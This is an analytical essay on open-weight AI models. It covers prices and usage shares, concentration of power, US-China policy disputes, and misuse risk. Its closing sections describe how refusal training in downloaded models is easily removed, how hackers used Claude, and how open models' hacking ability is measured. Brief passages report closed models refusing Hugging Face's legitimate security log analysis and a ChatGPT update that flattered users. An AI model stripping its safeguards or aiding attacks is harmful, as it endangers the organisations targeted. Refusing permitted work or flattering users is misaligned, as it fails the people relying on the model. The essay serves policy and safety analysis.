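The smaller estimate probably understates what open models are worth, because it assumes that closed developers would not raise their prices if open competitors disappeared. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided to cut the prices of two models by 80% and 20%, and that Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Sonnet 5. If Chinese models caused these decisions, people who have never used an open model have gained from them. According to Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, Mozilla attributes most of a fifty-fold fall in the price of GPT-4-level answers over three years to open-weight releases. But cheaper ways of running models and competition between closed developers would have lowered prices anyway, and nobody has measured how much of the fall is due to openness.

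### Whether users overlook better models

The $24.8 billion counts as a missed saving only if users would have been better off with the open model, and test scores are an imperfect guide to whether they would. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on a public programming test but trailed it by 27 points on Amazon's private tasks. Someone who saw only the public scores would think a customer who chose Opus for work like Amazon's had been careless.

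Switching also costs money, and Nagle acknowledges in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the estimate leaves this out. A small firm that uses a million tokens a day would have paid about $680 a year at the average closed price and $84 at the average open one. The saving of roughly $600 might not pay for one engineer to spend a day testing the new model. A firm that uses a billion tokens a day would save about $600,000 a year, which easily justifies the work. Most of the gain from lower prices therefore goes to heavy users.

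Other reasons for staying with closed models are harder to value. Some customers want the contractual assurances that a large closed developer can offer in case something goes wrong. Nagle and Yue also met organisations that wrongly thought an open model would reveal their data to competitors, or that a Chinese model would send their questions to China even when it ran on their own machines. They could not separate mistakes from good reasons, so they present the $24.8 billion as the value of everything other than price and test scores that keeps people with closed models. Nagle also advises the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, as its chief economist.

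If ignorance of open models was a large part of the explanation, usage should have shifted toward them as they became better known, and it did. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a gateway through which businesses use models from many developers. The table shows open-weight models' share of usage on that gateway. The figures come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) and, for August, from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

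| Month in 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the share of tokens had passed 70%. The split on OpenRouter has also reversed. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts open-weight models at 69% of the tokens he could classify there, compared with about 20% in Nagle and Yue's data.

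The August figures imply that an open-weight token cost about an eighth as much as a closed one, almost the same discount that Nagle and Yue found on OpenRouter a year earlier. So usage rose greatly while the discount hardly changed. Customers may have learned about the cheaper models, but the models also improved, and customers found new uses for them. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) says that agents (programs that call a model many times to finish one task) sent 79% of its tokens in November, up from 19% a year earlier. A few agents running on cheap models can greatly increase open models' share of tokens even if most organisations have not switched.

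Vercel's customers can change models by editing one line of code, so other businesses have probably moved more slowly. Vercel also counts only four Chinese developers as open-weight and values all usage at the developer's list price, which overstates spending when an outside host charges less. Still, the usage gap among these customers, which seemed in 2025 to come from stubborn habit, had largely disappeared by the following autumn, while most of the revenue gap remained.

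### Gains that prices miss

A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can use it on patients' records without sending them to another company. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy among the reasons for adopting open models, along with the ability to inspect and modify them. But the low price of open models comes from hosts that share their machines among many customers, so an organisation often has to choose between privacy and the low price. A server with eight suitable chips costs several hundred thousand dollars. For $300,000, the hospital could buy about 1.3 trillion tokens from a host at the average 2025 price for open models. Running its own large model makes sense only if the hospital has a great deal of work for it or if privacy is worth the extra cost, though a smaller model on an ordinary computer may be good enough.

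People can also adapt open models to languages that developers neglect. A model's list of tokens usually suits English best, so the model breaks words in a language such as Swahili into more pieces and needs more computing to process the same message. Its training data also contains less Swahili than English. Someone with the weights can add Swahili tokens to the list and train the model further on Swahili text. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit that answers text messages from pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, did this with Llama in 2023. Customers of a closed model can sometimes pay the developer for further training, but they cannot change its list of tokens.

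Researchers need a model's weights for some experiments. With the weights, they can record the numbers inside the model as it produces an answer, change some of them and see how the answer changes. Hosted services normally do not allow this. Researchers with the weights can also repeat an old experiment on exactly the same model.

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, tested whether the release of Llama, which Meta announced on February 24, 2023, led to more research or only replaced the older models that researchers already used. Habibi compared about 6,400 people who had contributed to the code for papers on language models with about 4,800 people who worked on popular software unrelated to AI. Habibi measured each person's weekly contributions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, relative to that person's average before the release. Going from an average of ten contributions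 a week to twelve would be a 20% rise. Habibi excluded Meta employees.

After the release, activity rose significantly among the language-model researchers compared with the other group. The result held under several methods and ways of identifying researchers. But Habibi had no data on who used Llama, and other events could also have increased activity. ChatGPT was three months old when Meta announced Llama, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks later. Programmers outside AI had less reason to respond to these events, so comparing researchers with them cannot separate Llama's effect from the general excitement. Habibi accepts that the study cannot support strong causal claims. It does make a boost to research plausible, as do the many models that people built on Llama.

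### Who still cannot benefit

Free model weights help least where computing and skilled people are scarcest. A university without suitable chips can rent a large model from a host, but it needs a reliable internet connection and a way to pay a foreign company. A small model on a laptop avoids both problems, but its answers are weaker, often most noticeably in less common languages. Someone also has to choose the model, connect it to local records, check its answers and install security fixes. Carey reports that even large companies are struggling to put open models to regular use. A rural clinic with no programmer will find it harder still, and may do better with a finished product built on either an open or a closed model.

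Price still matters to governments and larger organisations in poorer countries. Nagle told Eastwood that countries without much to spend will turn to open models. These countries will benefit more if a local group can adapt one model for many users, as Jacaranda did, because only that group then needs the chips and engineers.

### What a narrower gap does to closed developers

Zhang and colleagues estimated what customers gain when open models narrow the gap with closed ones, and how this affects the reward for building a better closed model. Their calculation has four steps.

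1. They measured the gap in ability between the best closed model and the best open-weight one. From early 2024 to May 2026, it fell from 0.76 to 0.39, in units of the typical spread between models.
2. They asked what a further narrowing of about that size would do to the market of spring 2026, where their open alternative had 19% of usage. The improvement would make it about 2.7 times as attractive. For every 81 units of usage that went to closed developers, the open alternative would then have 51 instead of 19. Its share would rise to 51 out of 132, or 39%.
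3. They converted the customers' gain into money, which requires an estimate of how strongly customers respond to price. If customers respond strongly, a fairly small price cut would have pleased them as much, and the gain is worth 18% of the market's annual paid revenue. If they respond weakly, it is worth 49%.
4. They compared what a closed developer earns from improving its model with what everyone gains from the improvement.

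The last step compares a developer's gain from improving its model with society's gain. The developer takes some customers from rivals, and the rivals' lost profit makes society's gain smaller than the developer's. But customers also get a better model without paying the full value of the improvement, which makes society's gain larger. Before the narrowing, rivals lose $74 for every $100 of benefit that customers keep, so society gains $26 more than the developer does. Afterwards, rivals lose only $51, because more of the customers that a closed developer wins would otherwise have used an open model, and no closed rival loses profit on them. Society then gains $49 more than the developer.

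Even before the narrowing, developers have less reason to improve their models than the benefits would justify, and good open models increase the shortfall. Customers gain the 18% to 49%, so this shortfall does not mean that they are worse off. Zhang and colleagues leave out any harm that more capable models might do, so a reader who worries about such harm need not accept that the industry invests too little.

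The figures are rough. The calculation assumes that rivals don't change their plans, although a simulation in which two developers respond to each other gave a result in the same direction. The 19% is also only a stand-in for open models' share. It measures traffic that the economists could not match to a tested model, which went mostly to small models and versions adapted by outsiders, while the gap in the first step is for the best open-weight models.

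### Whether open models could end the boom

Mark Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation, argues in the Financial Times column *Open source could pop the AI bubble* that open models could cause a crash. He says investors value AI companies on the assumption that only a few can build the best models and will be able to charge monopoly prices. If open models do most jobs as well for much less, he says, those companies will never earn the expected profits. Surman expects investors to realise this when a large business publicly switches to an open model, or when a very popular app runs on one. Like Nagle, Surman works for an organisation that promotes open software, and his column relies on Nagle and Yue's savings estimate, which is uncertain. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) makes a similar case from newer evidence. Investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion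 each just as Chinese developers were releasing models almost as good at far lower prices.

The usual reply is that customers still pay for the best model. In July 2026, Anthropic received 65% of all spending on Vercel's gateway, and more than 80% of spending on programming, although its tokens cost on average 4.4 times as much as everyone else's and customers could easily leave. Vercel concludes that customers first decide how good a model a task needs, then look for the cheapest one of that quality. Cheap open models had mostly taken simple work that brought in little money.

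That reply has weakened since June. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, both built for long tasks, accounted for the whole increase in open-weight models' share of spending in July. Customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for them as for DeepSeek's models. Open-weight models were therefore also starting to compete for expensive work, and their share of spending rose again in August. But total spending on the gateway grew by 37% in July, so spending on closed models grew by about 30% even as their share fell.

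### Whether openness could reduce the investment it depends on

Suppose a closed model costs $1 billion to develop and is expected to bring in $2 billion in sales, with running costs of $800 million. That leaves $1.2 billion, which is enough to recover the development cost. If open competitors force the developer to cut its price by 30%, the same usage brings in $1.4 billion and leaves $600 million, so the project loses $400 million. Usage would have to rise by two-thirds for the developer to break even.

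Usage was growing fast enough for that in 2026. Tokens on Vercel's gateway rose by 59% in July, although few markets can sustain such growth for long. Competition can also make closed developers invest more. According to Zhang and colleagues, a leading developer with 27% of the market would rise to 46% if it moved slightly ahead of its equals and drop to 14% if it fell slightly behind. A company in that position will keep spending on better models as long as it can raise the money.

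In a crash, usage might stop growing and investors might refuse to wait. Low prices would then do much more damage, to open developers as well as closed ones. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of usage but only 4% of revenue, and outside hosts take part of that revenue. Judging by Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, a very good open model can earn more. Even so, Habibi predicts from a theoretical model that once good open models exist, developing new ones will be profitable only for large companies, because they can use the new models in many of their own products.

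Less investment by closed developers would leave open developers with fewer new ideas to copy and fewer good answers to train on. It might also change what open developers choose to publish. Among 86 models that Habibi examined, a ten-point larger lead (on a 100-point scale) over the best existing open model was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release. If closed developers cut back and an open developer moved well ahead of other open developers, it would have more reason to keep its next model closed.

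Nvidia and Amazon are less exposed to this problem because they sell the computing power that open models need. If low prices drove other investors away, these companies would probably pay for a larger share of new open models and have more say over what those models were good at and whose chips they ran on.

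## Whether open models spread control or leave it concentrated

Nvidia and Amazon can influence which open models people make next, but they cannot stop anyone from running a copy that is already public. Some supporters of open models care about this more than about price. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. But downloadable models do not equally weaken every form of power over AI, which can mean setting its price, deciding what people may do with it, or using it to dominate others politically or militarily.

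### Prices, permissions and force

The clearest effect of open models is on prices. A company with the only good model can charge whatever customers will pay, but a free model of similar quality gives those customers an alternative. Competition between companies that host the free model then lowers the price of using it, as happened with DeepSeek's V3. But those hosts still need chips and data centres, and many people use AI through phones, search engines and office software that a few companies own. Even on Vercel's gateway, where switching between models is unusually easy, developers of closed models received most of the spending in August 2026.

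A closed developer also decides what its customers may do. It can refuse a request, close an account or replace the model overnight, and a government can pressure it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the White House and Anthropic disagreed about a security flaw in the summer of 2026, and that export controls then forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Nobody could have switched off a downloaded model that way. Refusals can also affect people with legitimate requests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* recounts that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of a break-in that July, closed models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models it could run itself.

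People who have the weights can look for unwanted behaviour and train it away. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Few users have the skills or machines to do this. Most rent an open model from a host, which can set its own rules, and they get whatever biases and gaps the developer left in it.

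Open models can spread political and military power, but they can also add to the power of those who already have it. A newspaper, a small country or an army can run an open model, and no foreign company can withdraw it. In February 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over whether Claude could be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A developer can enforce limits on use only while it controls the model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool from one of Meta's Llama models, even though Meta's terms prohibited military use. A state's strength also depends on chips, weapons, surveillance data and secret models, and publishing a model's weights doesn't give others access to these.

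### The threat of a ban and the industry's letter

American officials had discussed restricting Chinese open models well before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several plans from 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with foreign organisations, and drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers over supply chains. The White House considered making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models, and security officials considered warning companies against using them. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation stopped all of these plans, but some of those colleagues had left by July 2026, and the release of Kimi K3 revived the idea of restrictions.

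David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. An anonymous source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The source did not name the laboratories.

Officials distinguished between open models and Chinese companies. Michael Kratsios defended legitimate distillation as part of open innovation in the same week that he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. That week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened sanctions and Entity List designations (both statements are in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). According to a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such. The distinction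 was hard to maintain in practice because most of the best open-weight models were Chinese.

On July 24, Nvidia and 24 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task. They also say open weights create competition among model developers, chipmakers, cloud companies and application builders, and let customers keep control of their data and of what they learn. They warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They admit that developers lose control of weights after publishing them, but oppose prohibiting open weights. They ask the government to expand access to computing, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They do not mention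 China, although the reported ban concerned Chinese models.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, lists more than 200 organisations. Most of the well-known ones sell something that becomes more valuable, or cheaper to make, when models are free.

| Main business | Some of the signatories | What free models do for them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | Every copy needs hardware |
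| Cloud computing | Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave | They can rent out models that others paid to develop |
| Software built on AI models | Replit, Perplexity, ServiceNow | An important input costs less |
| Open-weight models | Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI | A ban on open weights would stop their own releases |
| Mostly closed models | OpenAI, Google | Mainly competition |

Mozilla, Vercel and Interconnects, which publish widely used figures on open models, also signed. OpenAI and Google are the exceptions to the pattern, because cheap open models take business from them. But signing did not oblige them to release anything, so they gave up little by doing it.

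The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises later New York Times reporting that senior officials, including Bessent and the White House chief of staff, had discussed sanctions and even barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models. According to that report, OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. The White House then left open models out of its voluntary framework for AI developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says officials seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

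In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. By mid-October it had not listed any over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models...* (2026). How much a listing would have changed is also unclear. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, and American businesses were still paying to use its GLM models in 2026.

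### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei responded on July 27 in a post on the website of Anthropic, the only leading American lab that had not signed. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses.

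Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether the models are open or whether American businesses use them. The most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services. His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models or lose control of them. He thinks open weights may increase that risk, but that banning American companies from using them would not help, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

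He therefore supports stopping the sale and smuggling of advanced chips to China, acting against large-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release. He argues that China cannot overtake the United States without American chips, and that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the frontier but not past it.

Critics say this position protects Anthropic's business. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its high prices depend on customers having no equally good alternative. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" mostly about money and market power, according to The Decoder. Amodei agrees that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says that this has never been his goal and that he has held the same views for years.

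Amodei's public opposition to the ban counts in his favour, because a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. But his other proposals would also help the company. Chip controls make it harder for Chinese developers to train competing models, and action against distillation protects what Anthropic sells. Testing would apply to Anthropic too, though a rich company can afford it more easily than a small one. The New York Times report of lobbying for restrictions on rivals does not necessarily contradict Amodei, since those restrictions could be these measures rather than a ban. The signatories also have commercial motives, so we can't use motives to decide which side is right.

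The two sides also fear different concentrations of power. The signatories fear that a few American companies will control AI, while Amodei mainly fears that a hostile government will. A policy meant to stop a hostile government can give those companies more control. When the American government keeps chips from the Chinese army, it also keeps them from Moonshot and DeepSeek, which could use them to train open models that compete with Anthropic's.

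### Whether newcomers can compete without owning the machines

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West doubted that open weights could do much to reduce market power. In a 2023 working paper and a 2024 article in Nature, they argued that to compete, a company needs not only a model but also computing power, data, skilled workers and a way to reach customers. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes them describing "specialized and costly resources" that a few large technology companies hold. Even free software can add to those companies' influence. Meta, for example, can easily use what outsiders build with PyTorch because its own systems run on the same software. The three also warned that companies used the language of openness to resist regulation.

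Several newcomers got near the frontier, so these resources did not keep everyone else out. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot was only three years old when it released Kimi K3. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes China moving from as much as five years behind the United States to only a few months behind. Data was less of an obstacle than the argument suggested, since DeepSeek assembled enough text to train V3 without owning a search engine or social network. Published methods and distillation also helped newcomers catch up.

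The newcomers have been less independent in computing power. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, and Nvidia has invested in Thinking Machines. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, for example by renting them in another country (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also restricts chip sales to outside data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as losing access to chips and distillation at once. If one government department can threaten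 a whole group of developers, control over computing is still highly concentrated.

Open models only partly spread control over distribution. DeepSeek's chatbot app topped Apple's American download chart in January 2025, so an outsider can reach the public quickly. But within days the app had disappeared from Italian app stores, after the country's data-protection authority questioned how the company handled personal information. Italians could still download the weights, though few would have known how to run them.

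Widder, Whittaker and West therefore seem to have underestimated how many companies could train a strong model, but they were largely right about who controls the resources needed to train and run one.

### Openness, races and monopoly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point about computing power in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He considered a race to build AI far more capable than people, in which developers promptly publish their code and scientific ideas. If everyone has the same methods, developers differ mainly in their data and computing power, so more of them stay close to the lead. That makes it less likely that one company or small group will keep all the benefits of advanced AI.

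A close race discourages developers from taking time to make their systems safe. Suppose a developer has built a very capable system and needs another six months to make it safe. If a careless rival is three months behind, the developer will lose its lead by waiting, and perhaps its influence over what happens next. Adding a safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable can also put a developer behind. The more developers there are near the front, the harder it is to get all of them to wait.

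The best open-weight model was about three months behind the public frontier in early December 2026, so a six-month pause by every closed laboratory would probably have let open developers catch up with the models already on sale. But closed laboratories also compete closely with one another, so making every model closed would not have given Anthropic six months to spare if OpenAI and Google kept going. Openness adds more competitors, and they are harder to include in an agreement to pause. According to Axios, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier development.

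Bostrom was also unsure who would gain influence from openness. If computing power limits progress, shared methods favour those who can buy the most chips, mainly governments and the wealthy. If progress depends on one last idea, shared methods give a small group a better chance of finding it, because the group doesn't have to discover everything else first. Without sharing, each developer must make all the discoveries itself, and a group twice as large may have more than twice the chance of winning. Today's industry is somewhere between these cases, since leading laboratories hide their best methods and own enormous amounts of computing power.

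He does not think spreading power is always good. If AI made a terrible weapon cheap to build and hard to defend against, a world with many independent powers might be unable to stop someone from using it. Bostrom thought more openness about science and code would probably be good in the near term, but might later increase the risk of catastrophe through its effect on the race to develop AI. He favoured openness about safety methods and developers' goals in either case.

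He noticed that a company that starts open but can stop publishing whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share its most powerful systems. Meta released Llama models for three years, then withheld the weights of Muse Spark. The public still had the Llama models, but those releases did not oblige Meta to share later ones.

### What happens if the law requires openness

A government could try to solve this problem by forcing developers to be open. Xu and colleagues test such a rule in their two-period model. They define welfare as the combined profits of the developer, its later rival and the customer, plus the benefit to users.

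The rule changes nothing for a developer that would have chosen the Harvest strategy, because it would be fully open anyway. Under Defend, the rule forces the developer to publish what it was holding back. Welfare then rises because adaptation gets cheaper while the high fee stays the same, and the rival's model also becomes cheaper to adopt later.

Under Dominate, the developer charges a low fee to keep the customer. Full openness makes leaving so attractive that the customer will go anyway, so the developer has no reason to keep the fee low and raises it, from 0.5 to 2.5 in the paper's illustrative numbers. The customer then uses the model less in the first period, even though it is easier to adapt, but gains in the second period because switching to the rival is easier. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss is larger than the later gain.

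Putting their illustrative numbers into their formulas gives the following results, in arbitrary units of welfare.

| Value of experience (k) | Strategy without the rule | Welfare without the rule | Welfare with the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 154 | 154 | none |
| 0.20 | Defend | 56 | 154 | +173% |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 145 | 154 | +6% |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 159 | 154 | −3% |

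In the last row, first-period use falls from 5.4 to 3.1, while second-period use rises only from 13.6 to 14.1. With these numbers, the rule lowers welfare only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range analyzed, and never by more than 9%. Its benefit under Defend is far larger. Other numbers could widen the trap or remove it. The trap can also disappear if what the customer learns about one model is useful with another, because the developer then has trouble keeping the customer even without the rule.

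Xu and colleagues hold the ability of both models fixed, so their calculation leaves out the most serious economic objection to compulsory openness, that companies might stop developing expensive models if they had to give them away. It also leaves out safety. Their result is a good reason to check how developers would change their prices, but it cannot show whether the rule would be worthwhile overall.

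### Dependence on a few Chinese developers

By October 2026, most of the tokens on Vercel's gateway went through models from the four developers it counts as open-weight, all of which are Chinese. Many customers who wanted to avoid depending on two or three American companies therefore now depend on a few companies under a single foreign government. Bostrom warned that open development could also make AI systems more alike, so that they fail in the same way. A hidden fault in one Qwen model could spread to many of the models that people have built from it.

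The Chinese government has encouraged open models while keeping the option of restricting them. In early July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In a speech later that month, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing, but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes both demands and concludes that the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

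In October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft could restrict models with 2 trillion weights or more, which would include Kimi K3, and models with certain world-leading abilities. The draft covers running restricted models on computers abroad but exempts access through a developer's online service, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). Foreign customers could therefore keep using restricted models through services that developers can cut off, but the government would control whether they could run the models independently of the developer.

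So far the releases have continued. Within a week of the proposal, a social media account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing (*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, argues that the government was making clear that it could stop the releases, but was not stopping them.

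The usual reply is that nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* says that, for this reason, an American ban would be nearly impossible to enforce. This argument is most convincing for small models, because most organisations have to rent access to a model as large as Kimi K3 from a cloud company. A government could cut off most of that model's users by forbidding cloud companies to host it, even if downloaded copies remained. Copies that stayed available would also fall behind if closed models kept improving, so a business that could no longer get new open models would eventually have to choose between a worse model and a closed one.

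Other suppliers would limit the damage from losing Chinese open models. Mistral, Thinking Machines, Nvidia and Amazon all released open-weight models in 2026. By Sebastian Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was about twelve weeks further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December. Losing every Chinese model then would have set users of open models back by about twelve weeks at most. The gap would grow if American developers had been learning from Chinese releases and no longer could. Users who moved to Ergo would also depend on one of the world's largest cloud companies for their next model, though they could keep the one they had.

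## How open release changes misuse, defence and safety research

A business can keep using a downloaded model when a government or a supplier wants to cut it off, and so can a criminal.

### What a developer gives up

The developer of a hosted model has several ways to stop people from misusing it. In August 2026, Z.ai described its safeguards when it introduced GLM-5.3, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Its service screened requests before they reached the model and checked the purpose of a task while the model worked on it. Z.ai had also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. According to Securities Times' *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, Z.ai stated that only this training would still work once the weights were public. People who run a model on their own machines do not have to run the developer's filters.

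That training is also fragile, because a model's tendency to refuse depends on its weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse. The institute's testers found that the safeguards of recent open models barely hindered them.

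A hosted service also lets the developer see what people are doing with its model. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, were using Claude against about thirty organisations. It closed their accounts and warned the victims. Its safeguards had not prevented the attacks, a few of which succeeded, but Anthropic would probably never have noticed them if the hackers had been running a downloaded model. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model, as OpenAI did in April 2025, within days of a ChatGPT update that made the model flatter users.

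Companies that host open models can add their own filters and monitoring, but an attacker can pick the host with the weakest filters or run the model privately.

### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) criticised many studies for showing what an open model could do without comparing it with what people could already do. They proposed measuring marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what is already possible with existing tools and models. If a model gives dangerous instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, its marginal risk is small.

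The method starts with a specific threat, such as a criminal sending fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The researcher works out how much of this already happens and how well existing defences cope. The researcher then measures what the open model adds and asks how easily defenders could adjust to it. Finally, the researcher states the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that few had completed these steps. The evidence of marginal risk was clearest for fake sexual images of real people, which open image generators had made much easier to produce. For hacking and biological weapons, the evidence was too limited to show whether open models added risk. These findings are out of date because the open models of early 2024 were far weaker than today's, but evaluators still use the method.

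How much risk a new open model adds depends on what we compare it with. It may add a lot compared with a world without AI, but very little compared with the open models people have already downloaded. A developer deciding whether to publish will naturally make the second comparison, which can hide a gradual rise in risk. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, no single release looks alarming, but together they raise it by 63%.

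Timing also matters, because if another company is going to publish an equally capable model in three months, releasing one now gives people access only three months earlier. But several developers can each use this argument, pointing to the others to excuse their own release.

### How far open models trail at hacking

AISI measures models' hacking ability in two ways. One is a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve 18 of them, while 8 require more than ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task. The other is a set of simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses, which test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. One network imitates a company with about 20 computers. A complete break-in requires 32 steps,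 which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts.

Epoch AI combines results from several hacking tests into an index, and published its estimate in October 2026.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, separate tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
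| AISI, simulated company | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, combined index | GLM-5.3 | the closed frontier at the time | 6 to 7 months |

The lag had been 6 to 10 months in AISI's tests of models from the first nine months of 2025. The American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6.

AISI trusts its simulated networks less than the separate tasks because it has fewer of them. A model that gets stuck halfway through a network may lack a hacking skill, or it may lose track of a long job. The networks also have no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that does well on them might fail against a well-defended company. However, AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so an attacker who did might get better results.

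Open models were also cheaper to use. A full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help attackers who can tolerate repeated failure. If an attack has a 5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success, and would cost about $24 with V4-Pro. But repetition does not help with a step that the model cannot do at all, and V4-Pro got less far into the simulated company than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a frontier model even when it was released.

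AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, they would reach the same level between August and November. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether they would.

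### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's test of it

In July the open models still looked well short of that level. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that involve turning a software flaw into a working attack. CAISI scored it at 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, but K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is being able to run any program on the target machine. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks, and takes the result as a sign that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat.

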